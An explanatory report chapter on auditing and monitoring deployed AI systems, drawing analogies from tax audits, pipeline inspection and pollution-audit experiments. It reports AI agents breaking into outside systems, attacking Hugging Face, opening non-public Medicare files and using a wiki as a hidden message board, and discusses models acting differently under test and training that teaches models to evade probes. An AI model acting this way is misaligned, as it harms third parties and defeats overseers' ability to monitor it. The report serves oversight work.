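Face-to-face audits led people to report more tax whether they came early or late, but letter audits did so only when they came late. The early ones, about half of all letter audits, were followed by slightly lower reported tax.

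The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. In *Audit Impact Study*, Erard, Kirchler and Olsen (2019) used a different weighting method on audits of returns for the same year and estimated that early face-to-face audits raised reported tax by more than 95%. They also found that reported tax fell after early letter audits and rose after late ones. To test their method, they looked at returns filed before a late audit began, which the audit could not have affected, and found no significant effect. This is reassuring, although unmeasured differences between audited and unaudited taxpayers could still bias the estimates.

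Nobody knows why early letter audits have this effect. In a survey that Beer and colleagues cite, most people who had received a letter audit said they had never been audited. But if taxpayers didn't take letters seriously, late letters should have failed too. Beer and colleagues also found that the tax issues covered did not explain the difference between early and late letters.

*Do tax audits have a dynamic impact?* reports similar evidence from Rwanda, where companies declared 28.5% more taxable income after comprehensive face-to-face audits and 23.5% less after narrow desk-based ones. In *One and Done or Repeat Inspections?*, Henning, Kotsogiannis and colleagues (2025) found that audits in Uganda raised the value-added tax that firms declared, but the increase came entirely from firms audited more than once.

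These studies measure what people do after an audit, not how many false returns each kind of audit detects, so we can't use their figures in the budget example. They do suggest that a check can change the behaviour of the people it examines, which the example leaves out. A company that answers a short questionnaire and hears nothing more may learn how little the examiner looks at and take less care with its next system. Or it might tidy up its records because it expects a closer look next time. The tax evidence fits either response, and no comparable study of AI companies shows which is more common.

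Random rechecks may also help here, because a company that passes the cheap check knows it may still be inspected further. A buyer should decide in advance what to do about companies that don't answer. Beer and colleagues cite a finding that 40% of people who receive a letter audit never respond to it or to the tax demand that follows. If the questionnaires for 40 of the 100 systems in the budget example came back blank, inspecting all 40 systems would cost $12 million. The buyer could instead keep those systems out of use until the companies answered.

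## In-line inspection of pipelines and products, and why software differs

An AI auditor who can do only a few thorough inspections has to guess where to look. Pipeline operators can often avoid guessing by using in-line inspection, in which an instrument travels through the whole pipe and measures its wall while oil or gas is flowing. AI auditors have no exact equivalent, partly because nobody has built the tools and partly because software differs from a steel pipe.

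### How a tool inspects a working pipeline

Pipeline crews have long used scrapers called "pigs" to clear wax out of pipes, so people call the versions with instruments "smart pigs". According to the *Fact Sheet* on in-line inspections from PHMSA, the US pipeline safety regulator, a crew loads the tool into a chamber at a valve or pump station, seals the chamber, and directs the flow to carry the tool into the main line. The crew takes the tool out at a second chamber downstream and retrieves its data.

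A magnetic tool magnetises the pipe wall as it passes. In a sound wall, the magnetic field spreads evenly through the steel. Where corrosion has removed metal, some of the field leaks out, and sensors record how much and where. Analysts have to infer the depth of the defect from the leakage.

An ultrasonic tool measures thickness more directly by sending a pulse of sound into the wall and timing the echoes from its inner and outer surfaces. Sound travels through steel at about 5,900 metres a second, so in a wall 10 mm thick the echoes arrive about 3.4 microseconds apart. If corrosion has thinned the wall to 7 mm, they arrive about 2.4 microseconds apart. Wax inside the pipe can spoil the reading, so PHMSA recommends cleaning first.

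Each tool misses some kinds of defect. PHMSA notes that a magnetic tool with its field turned by 90 degrees may find lengthwise cracks that ordinary magnetic and ultrasonic tools cannot detect. Operators find dents with another tool, which measures the bore with mechanical arms. A guide from the American Gas Association (2026) lists seven threats that suitable tools can assess, including corrosion, construction defects and excavation damage. The operator has to work out which threats a pipe faces before choosing a tool.

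Tools also differ in resolution. A low-resolution tool has fewer, more widely spaced sensors, so it can detect missing metal but can't measure its depth well. Inspectioneering's *A History of In-Line Inspection Tools* (2017) dates the first commercial magnetic tool to 1964 and the first high-resolution tools, which were more accurate and reliable, to the 1970s.

Even high-resolution tools have trouble with very small defects. *Advancements in the Detection and Sizing of "Pinhole" Metal Loss* (2014) reports simulations in which the signal from a small enough defect could not be distinguished from noise. Pinholes also looked shallower than they were, and adding more sensors did not help much. *Paradigm Busted* reports better results for Entegra's ultra-high-resolution tool. In tests on machined defects 3 mm wide, the tool reliably detected and measured those with a depth of at least 10% of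 the wall thickness on the inside of the pipe, or 20% on the outside. At the tool's full speed, the limits were 20% and 25%. These figures come from the vendor, which says that measurements of hundreds of real pinholes supported them.

### Checking the readings by digging

After an inspection, a crew can dig down to some of the reported defects and measure them by hand. A photograph in Oil & Gas Journal's *Special Report* shows a 1940s pipe that a crew has exposed and marked with a one-inch grid to measure the depth of the corrosion point by point.

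US rules require operators to follow an industry standard, API 1163, which sets out how to validate an in-line inspection. The standard has three levels of validation, according to the software company Irth. Level 1 requires no validation measurements, but it applies only where the reported defects pose little risk. At Level 2, the operator uses measurements to test whether the tool met its specification. At Level 3, the operator calculates how well the tool performed on that run.

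A few digs are weak evidence of a tool's accuracy. Suppose a vendor promises that 80% of depth readings will be off by no more than 10% of the wall thickness. The crew digs up 20 defects and finds that only 12 readings are that close. The 95% confidence interval for the tool's true success rate runs from about 36% to 81%, so the operator can't quite rule out that the tool performs as promised.

The Pipeline Operators Forum's *Field verification procedures for ILI* (2021) warns that operators often focus on confirming a reported defect and pay less attention to how well the whole inspection worked. Digging at reported defects reveals false alarms and wrong depth measurements, but not defects that the tool missed. To find those, the operator has to expose some pipe that the tool reported as sound. An AI buyer likewise needs to recheck a random sample of the systems that passed a low-cost audit.

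Vendors generally calibrate magnetic tools on manufactured defects, according to *Maximizing MFL ILI Sizing Confidence and Accuracy Using High-Resolution Field Measurement Data*, which argues that precise measurements of real corrosion can make the tools much more accurate. AI researchers who test auditing methods on planted faults have the same problem, and they have fewer real faults to measure.

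### When to inspect again

The depth of a defect helps the operator decide when to inspect the pipe again. Suppose a tool finds a defect 3 mm deep in a wall 10 mm thick. The operator must repair it before it reaches 6 mm, and expects it to grow by 0.3 mm a year:

(6 mm − 3 mm) ÷ 0.3 mm a year = 10 years

With a safety factor of two, the operator inspects again after 5 years. That is soon enough even if the defect grows twice as fast as expected, or if it is already 4.5 mm deep, but not if both are true.

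By the same calculation, better resolution allows a longer interval between inspections. If the reading could be wrong by 1 mm, the defect may already be 4 mm deep and would reach the limit in 6.7 years, so a 5-year interval is safe. If the reading could be wrong by 2 mm, the defect might reach the limit in 3.3 years, so an operator with the less accurate tool must inspect sooner or dig up the pipe to measure the defect.

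None of this helps with sudden damage. NETL (2018), a US government energy laboratory, notes that damage by third parties, bad weather and incorrect operation can happen anywhere at any time. According to GAO's *Gas Pipeline Safety*, a 2024 report by the audit office of the US Congress, corrosion caused only 16% of significant incidents on onshore gas transmission pipelines from 2010 to 2022, while equipment or material failure caused 43%.

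### Direct assessment, the cheaper method

Some pipes cannot take an in-line tool because the flow is too weak or the pipe was not built for one. Rebuilding the pipe may be expensive, and if it is a town's only supply, the work could cut off the town's gas. PHMSA's *Fact Sheet* on direct assessment gives these among the reasons for using that method, which is cheaper. The operator studies the pipe's records, surveys the pipe without exposing it, digs where corrosion seems most likely, and estimates how long the pipe will last.

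An operator using direct assessment may need to dig in only a few places. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, an operator using it for the first time to assess internal corrosion must examine at least two places in each covered section of pipe. For stress corrosion cracking, the minimum is three. The rules allow direct assessment only for corrosion and this kind of cracking.

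*Integrity Management of Gas Transmission Pipelines in High Consequence Areas* (2015), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), compares how many defects operators repaired after using each method from 2010 to 2013.

| Method | Repairs per 1,000 miles, pipelines that cross state lines | Repairs per 1,000 miles, pipelines within one state | All pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-line inspection | 649 | 709 | 663 |
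| Direct assessment | 86 | 307 | 264 |
| Pressure test | 21 | 46 | 35 |

These figures are not detection rates. Operators used the methods on different pipes, which may have had different numbers of defects, and some of the repaired defects might never have caused a failure. The gap between in-line inspection and direct assessment is also much smaller for pipelines within one state, where operators use direct assessment most.

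Accident records show more clearly how direct assessment can fail. The NTSB identified five incidents in populated areas from 2010 to 2013 that an assessment should have prevented. Operators had used direct assessment on four of the five pipes, but had dug up and examined only one of those four. Three of the four failures had causes other than corrosion, which made the method unsuitable for finding them. An operator using direct assessment has to guess both the threat and its location correctly, though four cases are too few to show how often the method fails.

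Operators do not always consider threats carefully. In the first round of federal inspections, inspectors found in 30% of cases that an operator had ruled out a threat without adequate justification, and in 56% that operators had not properly considered how threats might combine. The NTSB wanted regulators to stop operators from using direct assessment as their only method. *Pipeline Safety Alert*, a summary of later rule changes by the law firm Babst Calland, reports that operators may still use direct assessment, but only for the threats it can assess.

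Most AI audits resemble direct assessment more than in-line inspection. The auditor thinks of ways a claim could be false and tests those, so she can easily miss a fault she did not think of.

### Checking every product in a factory

Factories can use in-line inspection too. In a hypothetical bottling plant, every bottle passes over a scale and under a camera, which together catch 95% of faulty bottles. If 10 bottles in a batch of 1,000 are faulty, the plant misses an average of 0.5 faulty bottles per batch. If workers instead check a random sample of 50 bottles, the sample has about a 60% chance of containing no faulty ones, in which case the whole batch passes.

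Sampling is still the only choice for a test that destroys the product, such as finding the pressure at which a bottle bursts. It also works well when one cause affects the whole batch. If a worn mould makes every bottle too thin, a worker can find the fault by checking one.

A software company can copy a program exactly, so it doesn't need to sample the copies for manufacturing faults. An AI system's conversations are more like the bottles, because the system can handle one well and the next badly even though nobody has changed it.

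### Five conditions for in-line inspection

In-line inspection suits pipelines because five conditions usually hold:

- A fault leaves a physical trace where it occurs.
- The surface to inspect is finite.
- Damage usually grows gradually.
- Someone can check the readings by an independent method.
- The object does not react to being inspected.

A deployed AI system meets some of these conditions only partly, and whether it meets others depends on the fault. Whether its faults leave a trace is a question for research on model internals, which is discussed last.

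**A finite surface.** A computer can read all of a model's weights, because their number is finite, but an auditor cannot tell from them how the model will respond to every message. A model that recognises 50,000 word pieces can receive about 10⁹⁴ different messages of 20 pieces. No tool could try them all, so for inputs this condition fails in principle. A proof that covered a whole class of messages at once would get round the problem, but no established method provides one for large language models.

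She can do better by inspecting the system's actions. Customers can word a refund request in endless ways, but the refund assistant makes a limited number of payments each month. The shop can compare every payment with its policy, much as the bottling plant weighs every bottle. This would catch wrong payments but not false promises in the assistant's messages.

Pipeline corrosion grows gradually, so inspectors can use its growth rate to schedule the next inspection. An AI model's weights stay the same until someone changes them, but a developer can replace the model overnight, and a shop can change its instructions in a minute. These changes have no growth rate to put into the reinspection formula, and better tools cannot supply one. The auditor should therefore tie the next inspection to the next change instead of to a date.

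Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest, periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. A shop that rents its model can follow this advice only if the developer tells it about updates. Some faults grow gradually, though. If the assistant learns bad habits from its memory of earlier cases, the shop could measure how fast errors increase and use that rate to set an inspection interval, as a pipeline operator does.

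**Independent verification.** A crew can check a pipeline inspection reading by digging up the pipe and measuring the steel by hand. Auditors can check a refund just as well against the shop's bank statement. But a claim such as "the hiring tool is fair" has no agreed true value to check against until someone chooses a definition of fairness, and better instruments don't remove the need for that choice. Whether a model has a hidden ability is a matter of fact, and auditors only lack a reliable second method for finding out.

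Inspecting a pipe does not change how corroded it is, but some models behave differently when they detect a test. An instrument that took readings during ordinary use might solve this problem, because there would be no test to detect. However, a developer could spoil the instrument by training the model until the alarms stopped, since the model might learn to avoid the alarm without losing the fault. The developer would therefore need to use the instrument only for inspection, not for training.

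### Where software is easier to inspect

In some respects, software is easier to inspect than a pipeline. Each mile of pipe has its own soil, welds and history, so an operator learns little about one mile by measuring another and must run the inspection tool through every mile. Copies of the same AI version are identical. If 1,000 shops use the same assistant with the same settings, one thorough inspection costing $300,000 can serve them all, at $300 a shop.

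The saving disappears if the shops' assistants have different instructions, memories or tools. Identical copies also share their faults, so an inspector who misses a fault misses it in all 1,000 shops.

An AI company can also record every interaction, while a pipeline operator may have only one set of readings every few years. If the company has kept the conversation, the exact model version and the settings, an auditor can rerun a failure and change one thing at a time. She might remove the Finance instruction and see whether the false promise disappears. A pipeline investigator cannot restore a burst pipe and test it without the dent. But small differences in computing hardware can prevent an exact rerun, and privacy rules may limit what a company keeps.

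The auditor can also run experiments on a copy that would be reckless on the live system, such as training the copy on fraudulent refunds. Pipeline researchers can damage a spare length of pipe, but it will not be identical to the pipe in the ground.

### Model internals as a place to look for faults

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. If faults leave recognisable traces in those calculations, auditors might one day have a tool that inspects a model from the inside, as a smart pig inspects a pipeline.

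A probe is one simple instrument. A researcher collects replies known to be true or false and records the numbers that the model calculated while writing each one. She then looks for a weighted sum of those numbers that is usually high for false replies and low for true ones. After she sets a threshold, the probe can flag any new reply whose sum is above it. The probe covers every reply, as a smart pig covers every metre of pipe, but it checks only for the kind of fault she trained it to detect.

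Suppose a shop's assistant has 2,000 conversations a month and lies in two of them. A probe that catches 90% of lies and falsely flags 1% of honest conversations would flag about 22 conversations, of which about two would be lies. Staff could read all 22 and compare them with the shop's records, much as a pipeline crew digs where an inspection reports a defect. They would also need to read some unflagged conversations to learn what the probe misses.

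Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that such traces exist but that auditors cannot yet rely on them. Readings from inside the model helped Goyal and colleagues' programs recognise lies, but Sheshadri and colleagues' AI investigator did better with a text-based tool. Taylor and colleagues' auditors did worse than guessing even though they could examine the model's internals.

These poor results do not show that lies and hidden abilities leave no reliable internal trace. An instrument can also fail because someone looked in the wrong place or misread a good signal, so reliable traces may exist that current tools cannot detect.

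Other faults cannot be found by examining the model alone. The refund assistant's internals, for example, cannot show whether anyone has sent a request to Finance.

Even a good instrument for inspecting an AI system's internals would not replace tests of its behaviour. Pipeline operators similarly use both smart pigs, which measure the condition of the metal, and pressure tests, which force water through the pipe at more than its maximum operating pressure to see whether it holds. In an older report on gas pipelines, GAO concluded that neither method can substitute for the other, because each provides information the other does not.

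A buyer offered a scan of a model's internals can ask the same questions a pipeline operator asks about a smart pig. Which faults can it detect, and how often does it miss them or raise false alarms? Did anyone measure those rates on faults the scan's developers had not seen, and on the version now in use? If the vendor has tested the scan only on planted faults, a clean result should not replace a thorough inspection.

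## Watching a deployed system between audits

Even a thorough inspection describes a system only as it was when the auditor examined it. The company running the system can then monitor it with cheaper tools to catch faults in daily use and notice when configuration drift has made the audit out of date.

### Tools an operator can run all the time

| Tool | What it can reveal | Main cost | What it misses |
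|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of inputs, outputs and actions | What the system wrote and did in any past case | Storage, and protecting customers' data | Anything the operator didn't record, or that nobody reads |
| Automatic classifiers on every request | The kinds of harm that developers trained the classifier to recognise | Extra computing for every request | New kinds of harm, and well-disguised requests |
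| Human review of a random sample | Faults that nobody thought to build a classifier for | Staff time for each conversation | Rare faults, and faults that don't show in the conversation |
| Scheduled repeat tests | Changes in how the system handles the test cases | Running and grading the tests | Cases outside the test, and models that recognise it |
| Statistical checks of the served model | A replaced or altered model | From cents to a few dollars a year | What changed, and whether it matters |
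| Incident and complaint reports | Harm that someone noticed | Staff time to follow up | Harm that nobody notices or reports |

Most of the other ways of watching a system depend on logs, so the operator should decide early what to record. The shop with the refund assistant needs to log every action as well as the conversations, and keep a copy of Finance's queue. A simple program can then check each night for customers who were told their request was with Finance when it never arrived there.

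How soon staff find a fault depends on how many conversations they read. Suppose they read 100 of the shop's 2,000 monthly conversations, chosen at random, and always recognise a forbidden promise. If the assistant makes such a promise in 1% of conversations, they will find the first after about a month on average, but at a rate of 0.1% they will need about ten months.

Frequent repeat tests get expensive. DailyBench, a public project, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The shop could instead repeat its 300 test conversations once a month and after every change.

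### Checking that the served model is the audited one

A shop that rents its model may not know when the model changes, because providers often give no notice when they update a model, move it to different hardware, or switch to a cheaper version. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure worsened Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, even though the faults affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak.

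An inexpensive way to notice such changes is to send the same short prompt repeatedly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 commercial services every hour for over four months. Each time, they requested a single token in reply, along with the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared each day's averages with the next day's and flagged only jumps far outside a service's usual variation.

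The researchers found 37 suspected changes, but nobody confirmed any of them. They describe contacting four providers, of which two did not answer and two said they could not share details. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, these hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeating 100 benchmark questions every hour. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities.

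The other services need a black-box method. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts to which a model gives two different first words about equally often. Even a small change to the model usually makes it give the same one of those words every time. In a simplified version, the shop sends each of five such prompts three times. If the model has not changed, the three replies to one prompt start with the same word with probability 2 × (½)³ = ¼, and this happens for all five prompts with probability (¼)⁵, or about 0.1%.

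At that rate, a shop that ran the check every hour would get about nine false alarms a year. The researchers checked once a day and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They found eight such shifts across 53 services in 23 days. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI saying it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 a year per service. The researchers found suitable prompts for about three-quarters of the services they tried.

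Both methods only detect changes since the first check, so they can't show that the provider was serving the advertised model to begin with, or catch a provider that has sent a tenth of requests to a cheaper model from the start. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this that works if the auditor can download the advertised model. The auditor calculates how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which shift these scores for all replies together, so the auditor corrects for the shift and counts the replies whose scores are still unusual.

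The test needs 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16 in total. At each of the 26 ordinary honest services in the main trial, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. A shop that ran the test monthly at the service with the highest rate would have about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. When a tenth of the replies came from a substitute model, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 simulated set-ups. In one set-up it detected nothing, because the substitute was the previous release of the same model and its replies did not look unusual.

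A dishonest provider could recognise the test requests and send only those to the right model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns of this, and finds that probabilities, when a provider supplies them, give stronger guarantees than text. None of these checks covers the shop's own instructions, filters and tools, so the shop has to keep track of those itself.

### A cheap classifier that passes cases to a costlier one

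The most accurate automatic reviewer is often another large language model, but running one on every request could double an operator's computing bill. An operator can avoid most of that added cost by running a cheap classifier on all traffic and sending only some cases to the language model. This screens individual conversations in the same way that low-cost audits screen systems for thorough inspection.

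In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested such an arrangement at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The first classifier is a probe, which needs almost no extra computation because it reuses the monitored model's own calculations. The operator sets two thresholds on the probe's score. Requests below the lower threshold go through, those above the upper one count as attacks, and those in between go to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how the probe and the language model each performed alone.

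| Test set | Probe alone | Gemini 2.5 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests: false alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security: false alarms | 7% | 14% |
| Short attack requests: missed | 9% | 9% |
| Attacks that build up over several messages: missed | 26% | 14% |
| Attack requests that another AI model disguised: missed | 42% | 21% |

When the combination sent about 8% of requests to the language model, it had a lower overall error than either classifier alone and cost roughly one-fiftieth as much as using the language model for everything. The error bars are wide, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do little against attackers who keep adapting to the classifier.

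Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's version, which looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an early design, a small model screened everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one that cost three times as much. If checking one conversation with the larger model costs 1 unit, the average cost of the arrangement is

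⅓ + (0.10 × 1) = 0.43 units

The small model accounts for 77% of this cost, so escalating fewer cases could save at most another 23%. The better way to save money was to make the screening itself cheaper, which Anthropic did by replacing the small model with a probe.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system adds about 1% to computation, compared with 24% for the company's first version. In a month of real traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to get past it and found one serious weakness. That result is encouraging, but like other results of targeted testing, it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed in real use. All these figures also come from Anthropic's reporting on its own product.

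A classifier that uses little compute can confidently pass an attack, and the second classifier, which uses more, then never examines it. The operator should therefore also send the second classifier a random sample of the cases that passed, as with random rechecks of whole systems. A company that rents a closed model cannot build a probe, but it can run a classifier on the text or ask the developer what the developer's classifiers cover.

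### Keeping an audit valid

An operator can use alarms from these tools to decide when to repeat an audit, but only if the auditor has written down what her conclusions depend on. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The following procedure is one way to do this.

1. Record the exact configuration. For the refund assistant, this means the model's name and version, the provider, the full instructions, the filter settings, the tools and their permissions, and the contents of the memory. The auditor can store a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character.
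2. Next to each conclusion, list the changes that void it. A conclusion about what the assistant says depends on more of the configuration than one about who approves large refunds.
3. Name the events that trigger a new review even if the configuration looks the same, such as a serious complaint, an alarm from a check of the served model, or an incident at another company that uses the same model.
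4. Give each conclusion an expiry date, in case a change goes unnoticed.

A shop can set an audit result's expiry date based on how often unnoticed changes happen. The hourly checks of 189 services found 0.86 suspected changes per service per year. If changes come at random at that rate, the probability of at least one is 19% within three months, 35% within six, and 58% within a year. A shop that accepts a one-in-five risk of relying on an outdated result should let it expire after three months. If it also runs an hourly check of the served model, it can choose a later date. The rate ranged from no detected changes at OpenAI to 2.2 a year at Fireworks, so a shop should use its own provider's record if it can get one.

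Audit findings also go out of date at different speeds. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to age fastest, because people keep finding new ways to manipulate models and developers release major new ones roughly every 110 days. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and findings about governance last longest.

Suppose an audit in March found that the refund assistant made no forbidden promise in 300 random test conversations, that the payment software blocks any refund above $30 until a human approves it, and that staff compare refunds with the policy every month. The shop then makes three changes.

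| Change | No forbidden promises | Approval above $30 | Monthly comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop adds a paragraph on Christmas returns to the system prompt | Void | Still valid | Still valid, if staff use the new policy |
| The assistant gets a tool for changing delivery addresses | Void | Still valid, but no longer enough | Needs to cover address changes |
| The provider replaces the model | Void | Still valid | Still valid |

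After changing the system prompt, the shop repeats the 300 conversations with new cases and adds targeted ones about Christmas. The new paragraph could affect more than Christmas returns, because the model processes all its instructions together.

The new tool needs more thought because a customer might use it to change the address on an order, then report the parcel lost and claim a $29 refund. The shop could lose both the goods and the money, even though the payment software would still work exactly as the auditor found. The auditor has to examine what the assistant can do with both tools together, and the shop should keep the new one switched off until she has.

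Replacing the model voids every result that came from talking to the assistant, even if the new model scores better on benchmarks. It also voids any outside audit of the old model that the shop relied on. The conclusion about the approval limit still holds because ordinary software enforces the limit. If the limit had been only a sentence in the assistant's instructions, all three changes would have voided that conclusion too. The shop should ask its provider for a fixed model version and advance notice of changes, so it can keep using the audited model while it tests the new one.

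### How long incidents went unnoticed in 2026

Several AI incidents in 2026 became known weeks or months after they began. The time a company takes to discover an incident shows how well its monitoring works. Disclosure may take longer because it also depends on lawyers, investigators and managers.

| Incident | Deployed or under test | When it happened | When the company learned of it | When it told others |
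|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files in Australia | Unclear | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the government |
| Anthropic's models broke into outside systems | Under test | During evaluations dating back to April | Unclear | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Under test | 11–13 July | 20 July | Full report on 26 August |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took between six and eleven weeks to learn what its agent had done, and the government learned of it twelve weeks after the event. The dates alone do not show whether the agent was working for a customer or taking part in a test. For Anthropic, up to four months passed between the earliest evaluations and the disclosure, but without a discovery date nobody can tell how much of that delay was due to slow detection.

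A week after the Hugging Face attack ended, OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company was evaluating several models with reduced safeguards, and that the main one was an internal-only research model. Unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* say OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) adds that after its own investigation, OpenAI asked for its credentials to be revoked and learned they already had been.

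The monitoring partly worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and that the company missed or did not act on several warning signs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI dates the behaviour that led to the breach to May. A faster alarm would have helped little if nobody had to respond to it. An operator should therefore decide in advance who reads each kind of alarm, how soon, and what that person may switch off.

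The three cases show that even companies with unusual expertise and strong reasons to watch closely can take a week or much longer to notice a fault. At least two of the cases happened during a developer's own tests, so we can't infer from them how quickly an ordinary company would notice a fault in a deployed assistant.

### Privacy, false alarms and self-monitoring

Monitoring means that a person or program reads what customers write. An operator can reduce the intrusion by removing names and account numbers before staff see a conversation, as Kramár and colleagues did with the user traffic in their tests. The operator can also delete logs early, but then it loses evidence. A company that deleted its records after 30 days would have lost those of 18 June before August. A reasonable compromise is to delete conversations early and keep the record of actions, such as payments and opened files,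 for longer.

Alarm volume is mainly a problem for large operators. If a classifier flags 0.05% of a chatbot's 10 million daily conversations, staff have 5,000 to review, which takes 52 people a full working day at five minutes each. At the same rate, the refund shop would get about one alarm a month from its 2,000 conversations. But the false-alarm rate depends on what customers ask about. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of harmless questions about security, so a company that sells a chatbot to security professionals could get far more false alarms than the shop.

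A harder objection to monitoring is that the company usually runs it and decides what outsiders learn. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the 27 June alert and the question of why OpenAI did not respond to it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, agreeing to have an outside auditor assess whether their controls work.

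An auditor can test a company's monitoring by planting harmless examples of known faults and measuring how many the company finds and how soon. Outsiders can also notice problems on their own. According to Fortune (2026), independent researchers found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German programming wiki, which OpenAI's agents had treated as a message board for about two months. The wiki's moderators had started deleting the pages in June. A company that wants to hear about such cases needs an address where outsiders can report them and someone to read the reports.

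In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. This weakens any monitor that looks for signs of bad intent in what a model writes before it acts, like the one AISI uses to find cheating. An operator can still log actions, compare payments with the policy and read complaints, none of which depends on the reasoning. But with these checks alone, it would catch some misconduct only after the model had acted, and would find it harder to tell a deliberate act from a mistake. The operator should require human approval before any irreversible action.

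## Who audits, who pays and what the rules require

A company that monitors its own AI system also decides what outsiders learn about it, which is one reason to bring in an outside auditor. But the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether to hire her again, so she has a reason to please the company she is supposed to judge.

### Why an auditor may prefer a narrow scope

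Suppose the shop with the refund assistant asks two auditors for quotes. One would charge $20,000 to run 300 test conversations. The other would charge $60,000 to run them and also compare the assistant's promises with Finance's queue and the shop's bank statements. Only the second could discover that refund requests never reach Finance. If the shop mainly wants a clean report to show its customers, the first audit is cheaper and more likely to produce one.

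The auditor who offers to test 300 conversations doesn't have to lie, because she tests what she said she would. But customers who read only "independently audited" can't tell her audit from a more thorough one, so they can't reward a shop for buying the better audit. After losing a few jobs this way, the more thorough auditor may start offering 300 conversations too.

An auditor also has her own reasons to keep the scope narrow. A narrow audit requires less access and fewer specialists, and it leads to fewer arguments with the client's managers. If something goes wrong later, nobody can blame her for missing a fault she never agreed to look for.

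Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement of a system. She also questions the objectivity of a firm that evaluates controls it helped to design. She runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so she knows the trade but has an interest in how it develops.

An auditor's reputation gives her a reason to be thorough, because buyers may stop trusting a firm that passes faulty systems. This works only if someone discovers the faults and connects them to the audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies it rated. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

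### The 2013 Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues also tested what happens when the audited company no longer controls the auditor. They ran this experiment with the same pollution regulator in Gujarat, at the same time as the one with extra inspections. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant they studied hired a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its water and smoke, and reported to the regulator.

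The system already had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost roughly $800. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

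Just before the 2009 audit season, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a changed system, which ran for two years.

| | Usual system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about $480 on average | A central pool, about $900 |
| Rechecks | None that affected the auditor | Unannounced second measurements for 20% of readings |
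| Pay for accuracy | None | Higher fees for accurate auditors in the second year |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Staff from engineering colleges did the rechecks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter received $700.

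The rechecks also showed that the usual reports were misleading, because they made the industry appear to be narrowly obeying the law. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the rechecks found 59%. Auditors put 73% of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% in the rechecks.

Under the changed system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the changed one, so better auditors joining the experiment can't explain the improvement.

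Plants under the changed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than the comparison group's. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be chance.

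Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator was much more likely to penalize them severely. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit, so a slightly dirty plant faced little risk from an honest report.

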